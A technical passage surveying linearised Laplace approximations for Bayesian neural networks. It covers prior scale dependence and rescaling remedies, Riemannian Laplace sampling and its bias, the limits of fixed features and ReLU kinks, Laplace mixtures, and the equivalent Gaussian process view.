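With plenty of data, the chosen precision δ is close to 1/q, so the prior variance of the output, qx²/δ, grows roughly as q². Going from a = b = 1 to a = 2, b = 0.5 multiplies this variance by about 4.5. The paper's Fashion-MNIST network showed the same relation. Across 20 rescaled copies, the logarithm of the chosen precision had a correlation of −0.97 with the squared length of the weights.

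Their remedy, rescaling each unit to a standard form, works because it changes the prior in the required way. An isotropic prior with precision δ at the standard form is equivalent to a prior with precision δD⁻² at the original weights, where D maps the standard form to those weights. For a = 2, b = 0.5, the balanced standard form is a = b = 1, and with δ = 0.5 the precisions for a and b are 0.125 and 2. The kernel is then (0.25/0.125 + 4/2)xx′ = 4xx′, the same as at the standard form.

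In a deep network, rescaling one unit changes the lengths of its neighbours' weights, so the algorithm sweeps through all units repeatedly. It always converged within 200 sweeps, though Pal and Rai have no general proof of convergence. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network whose calibration improved, the standard KFAC posterior gave an average confidence of 53% at 77% accuracy. The standard form raised the average confidence to 64%, but the network was still underconfident.

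Batch normalisation breaks the pairwise symmetry, so for residual networks the method covers only the last layer. The trained weights there are nearly balanced, but this protection is easily lost. When Pal and Rai randomly rescaled a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 without changing its outputs, the negative log-likelihood of the last-layer posterior rose from 0.759 to 1.036.

Antorán Cabiscol proposes another prior that solves the problem, the diagonal g-prior, which sets each weight's precision to α times the corresponding diagonal entry of G. Rescaling multiplies the diagonal of G by D⁻², so the prior adapts without any search for a standard form. In the two-weight network it gives the kernel 2xx′/α for all nonzero a and b.

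Using the linear model's own optimum is sometimes enough. Tuning δ together with μ in the two-weight network gives the kernel 5.25xx′ for both a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5, because both features are multiples of x and adjusting δ can fully offset the change in weights. Adjusting δ cannot do this in a network whose features differ in shape.

### Posteriors that follow the curves

Weights that give the same network function can lie along curves, which linearisation replaces with their tangents at θ*. Roy and colleagues therefore describe linearised Laplace as invariant to reparameterisation only infinitesimally, for small steps from θ*. Riemannian methods use a measure of distance that varies across weight space, and draw samples along curved paths.

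Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, treat the loss as a surface over the weights and measure distance along it. The metric is I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, where ∇L is the gradient of the regularised loss. To draw a sample, they take a vector v from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the curved equivalent of a straight line, from θ*. The sample is the point the geodesic reaches after one unit of time. Where the loss is flat, the path is straight and the sample matches the ordinary one. Where the loss rises, part of the path's length goes into the increase in loss, so the weights move less far, and the path bends towards lower loss.

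The table shows each method's test negative log-likelihood (NLL) on six UCI classification datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the prior was tuned after training.

| Dataset | MAP | Linearised Laplace | Riemannian Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.454 |
| Glass | 2.084 | 1.365 | 1.047 |
| Ionosphere | 1.032 | 0.497 | 0.344 |
| Waveform | 1.076 | 0.640 | 0.459 |
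| Australian | 1.306 | 0.570 | 0.541 |
| Breast cancer | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.176 |

The Riemannian posterior performed best in every comparison without linearising the network, but the MAP networks were poor. Immer and colleagues chose the weight decay on validation data, and their MAP networks reached 0.42 on vehicle and 0.31 on Australian. The splits and architectures differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the gain may come from compensating for weak regularisation.

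On MNIST with 5,000 training images, a small convolutional network had an NLL of 0.115 with the Riemannian posterior, 0.167 with MAP and 0.204 with linearised Laplace. The Riemannian posterior's calibration error was worse than MAP's, at 2.5% against 1.1%.

Applying the construction to the linearised loss gave an NLL of 0.415 on the banana dataset, worse than the 0.325 for ordinary linearised Laplace. Bergamin and colleagues explain that the linearised loss is low only near θ*, which keeps the samples too close to the trained network and makes the predictions overconfident. Computing each path from a different random batch of data loosened this constraint and lowered the NLL to 0.298.

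Each sample requires solving a differential equation numerically, with gradients and Hessian-vector products over the data at each step. The number of steps grows with the number of weights, so the experiments are limited to small networks.

The metric also has a systematic bias. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*, show that the samples are too narrow even when the true posterior is Gaussian. A geodesic has constant speed under its own metric, so

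‖v(t)‖² + (v(t)·∇L)² = ‖v(0)‖²,

where the right-hand side uses the fact that the gradient is zero at θ*. The ordinary speed ‖v(t)‖ is therefore almost always below its starting value, and the path ends closer to θ* than it should. For a posterior N(0, 1) the surface is the parabola θ²/2, and a sample that belongs at 2 lands at about 1.53. Unlike the error of the ordinary Laplace approximation, this one does not disappear with unlimited data, and for Gaussian targets it grew as the dimension rose from 1 to 10. It might also be one reason why the method is insensitive to the prior, since a wide prior does less damage if the samples fall short.

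Yu and colleagues offer two corrections. The first chooses the starting velocity so that the path would end in the right place if the posterior were Gaussian, but it takes more computation and can be unstable. The second replaces the metric with the Fisher matrix plus the prior precision, which for the usual likelihoods is G + δI, recomputed at every point along the path. This correction is exact whenever the posterior is a smooth, invertible transformation of a Gaussian, and it reduces the number of function evaluations the solver needs.

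Roy and colleagues' Laplace diffusion also recomputes the GGN matrix as the diffusion proceeds. On CIFAR-10, using a residual network with 270,000 weights and the same prior precision for both methods, it reached 90.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.345, against 86.3% and 0.614 for linearised Laplace. It was only slightly better at detecting photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution, with an OOD-AUC of 0.862 against 0.854.

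It is less clear whether curved paths matter as much for larger networks. David found that on CIFAR-100, Gaussian samples around θ* alone gave most of the benefit of the TRL method, and the low-loss path added little. The path changed the predictions more when he fine-tuned a network on little data. Choosing the sampled directions at random instead of by curvature gave a slightly lower NLL but worse calibration.

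*Walking on the Fiber* (2025) samples many connected solutions around the MAP estimate instead of using a formula for the posterior's shape, because a simple low-rank summary of those solutions misrepresented the posterior. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies Bergamin and colleagues' construction to generative models, where it is important that sampled weights stay in regions of high posterior density.

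### Kinks and features that cannot move

The linearised model can change how much each feature contributes, but not the features themselves. This limitation is easiest to see with a rectified linear unit. Take f(x) = max(0, x − h), where the single weight h sets the position of the kink, and suppose training ended at h = 0. The derivative with respect to h is −1 for x > 0 and 0 for x < 0, so the linearised network is

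max(0, x) − h for x > 0, and 0 for x < 0.

At h = 1, the real network stays at zero until x = 1 and then rises. The linearised network jumps from 0 to −1 at x = 0, and the real network can never output −1. If h has a standard normal posterior, the linearised variance jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, whereas the real network's variance rises smoothly and equals 0.34 there.

Kinks also affect the uncertainty between data points. Foong and colleagues drew Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from a network with two rectified units, given two data points. The positions of the kinks varied between samples, and this variation produced much of the uncertainty between the points. The linearised model omits this variation because its kinks stay fixed at their trained positions.

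Smooth units such as tanh remove the jumps, and in a wide network with rectified units each kink accounts for only a small share of the variance. In both cases, the features still cannot adapt. The tanh expansion is accurate only while the unit's input changes by much less than about 1. For larger changes, the linearised output continues in a straight line while the real unit saturates.

Fixed features also limit what the model can learn from new data. When observations arrive in stages, the linear model can be updated after each stage, but its features still come from the old training set. In regression with fixed δ and σ², a new observation narrows the error bars by the same amount however surprising its target is. Retraining the network and linearising again addresses the problem directly, but loses the speed that makes the method attractive.

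### Probability in the wrong place

Linearisation fixes the underfitting of the BNN predictive, but the Gaussian approximation to the posterior can still put probability on the wrong weights. Bergamin and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which linearisation leaves unchanged because the model is already linear in its weights. When a straight line separates the data perfectly, the Laplace approximation gives substantial probability to weights that classify badly.

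The coin model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times out of ten, and the prior is weak, with δ = 0.01. The MAP estimate is θ* ≈ 5.2, where the likelihood is almost flat, so the Laplace standard deviation is about 4.0. The Laplace approximation then gives a probability of about 10% that the coin favours tails (θ < 0), while the exact posterior gives about 0.002%. The curvature at θ* doesn't reflect how steeply the likelihood drops at smaller θ. Refining the posterior by variational inference helps here, as it did on the digits dataset.

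A single Gaussian also covers only one mode. This matters only when other modes fit the data with different functions. In the two-weight network, the peak at a = b = −1 has the same function and kernel as the one at a = b = 1, so including it would not change any prediction.

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) addresses these by training several networks from different random starting points, fitting a Laplace approximation to each and combining them in a weighted sum. If two equally weighted networks predict 1 and 3 at some input, each with variance 0.5, the mixture has mean 2 and variance 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the variance within each network and 1 from the difference between their predictions. A single linearised network includes only the variance within a network, and an ensemble of plain networks includes only the variance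 between them. Training the mixture takes as many times longer as there are networks. TRL needs only one trained network, but as David notes, it stays in one low-loss region and cannot capture the variance between networks.

### What the Gaussian process inherits

The GP of the linearised network is the same model in another form, so it has the same faults, except any caused by approximations that the function-space calculation avoids.

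| Fault | In the Gaussian process |
|---|---|
| θ* is not a minimum | Avoided in regression if one conditions exactly |
| Scale of the weights is arbitrary | Inherited through the kernel |
| Kinks in rectified units | Inherited, because the kernel is discontinuous |
| Features fixed at θ* | Inherited |
| Gaussian posterior in classification | Inherited with Laplace's method, avoidable with others |
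| Other modes | Inherited, because each trained network has its own kernel |

In regression, exact conditioning finds the linear model's optimum without a separate search. For the two-weight network at a = 2, b = 0.5, the GP gives the target's correct log density, −2.37. Replacing the GP's mean with the trained network's output, as most implementations do, or evaluating the weight-space formula at θ* removes this benefit.

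The kernel J S0 Jᵀ depends on scale, so no calculation in function space can remove that dependence. The remedy has to change S0. The infinite-width tangent kernel avoids the problem because it does not depend on the trained weights, but its features do not adapt to the data.
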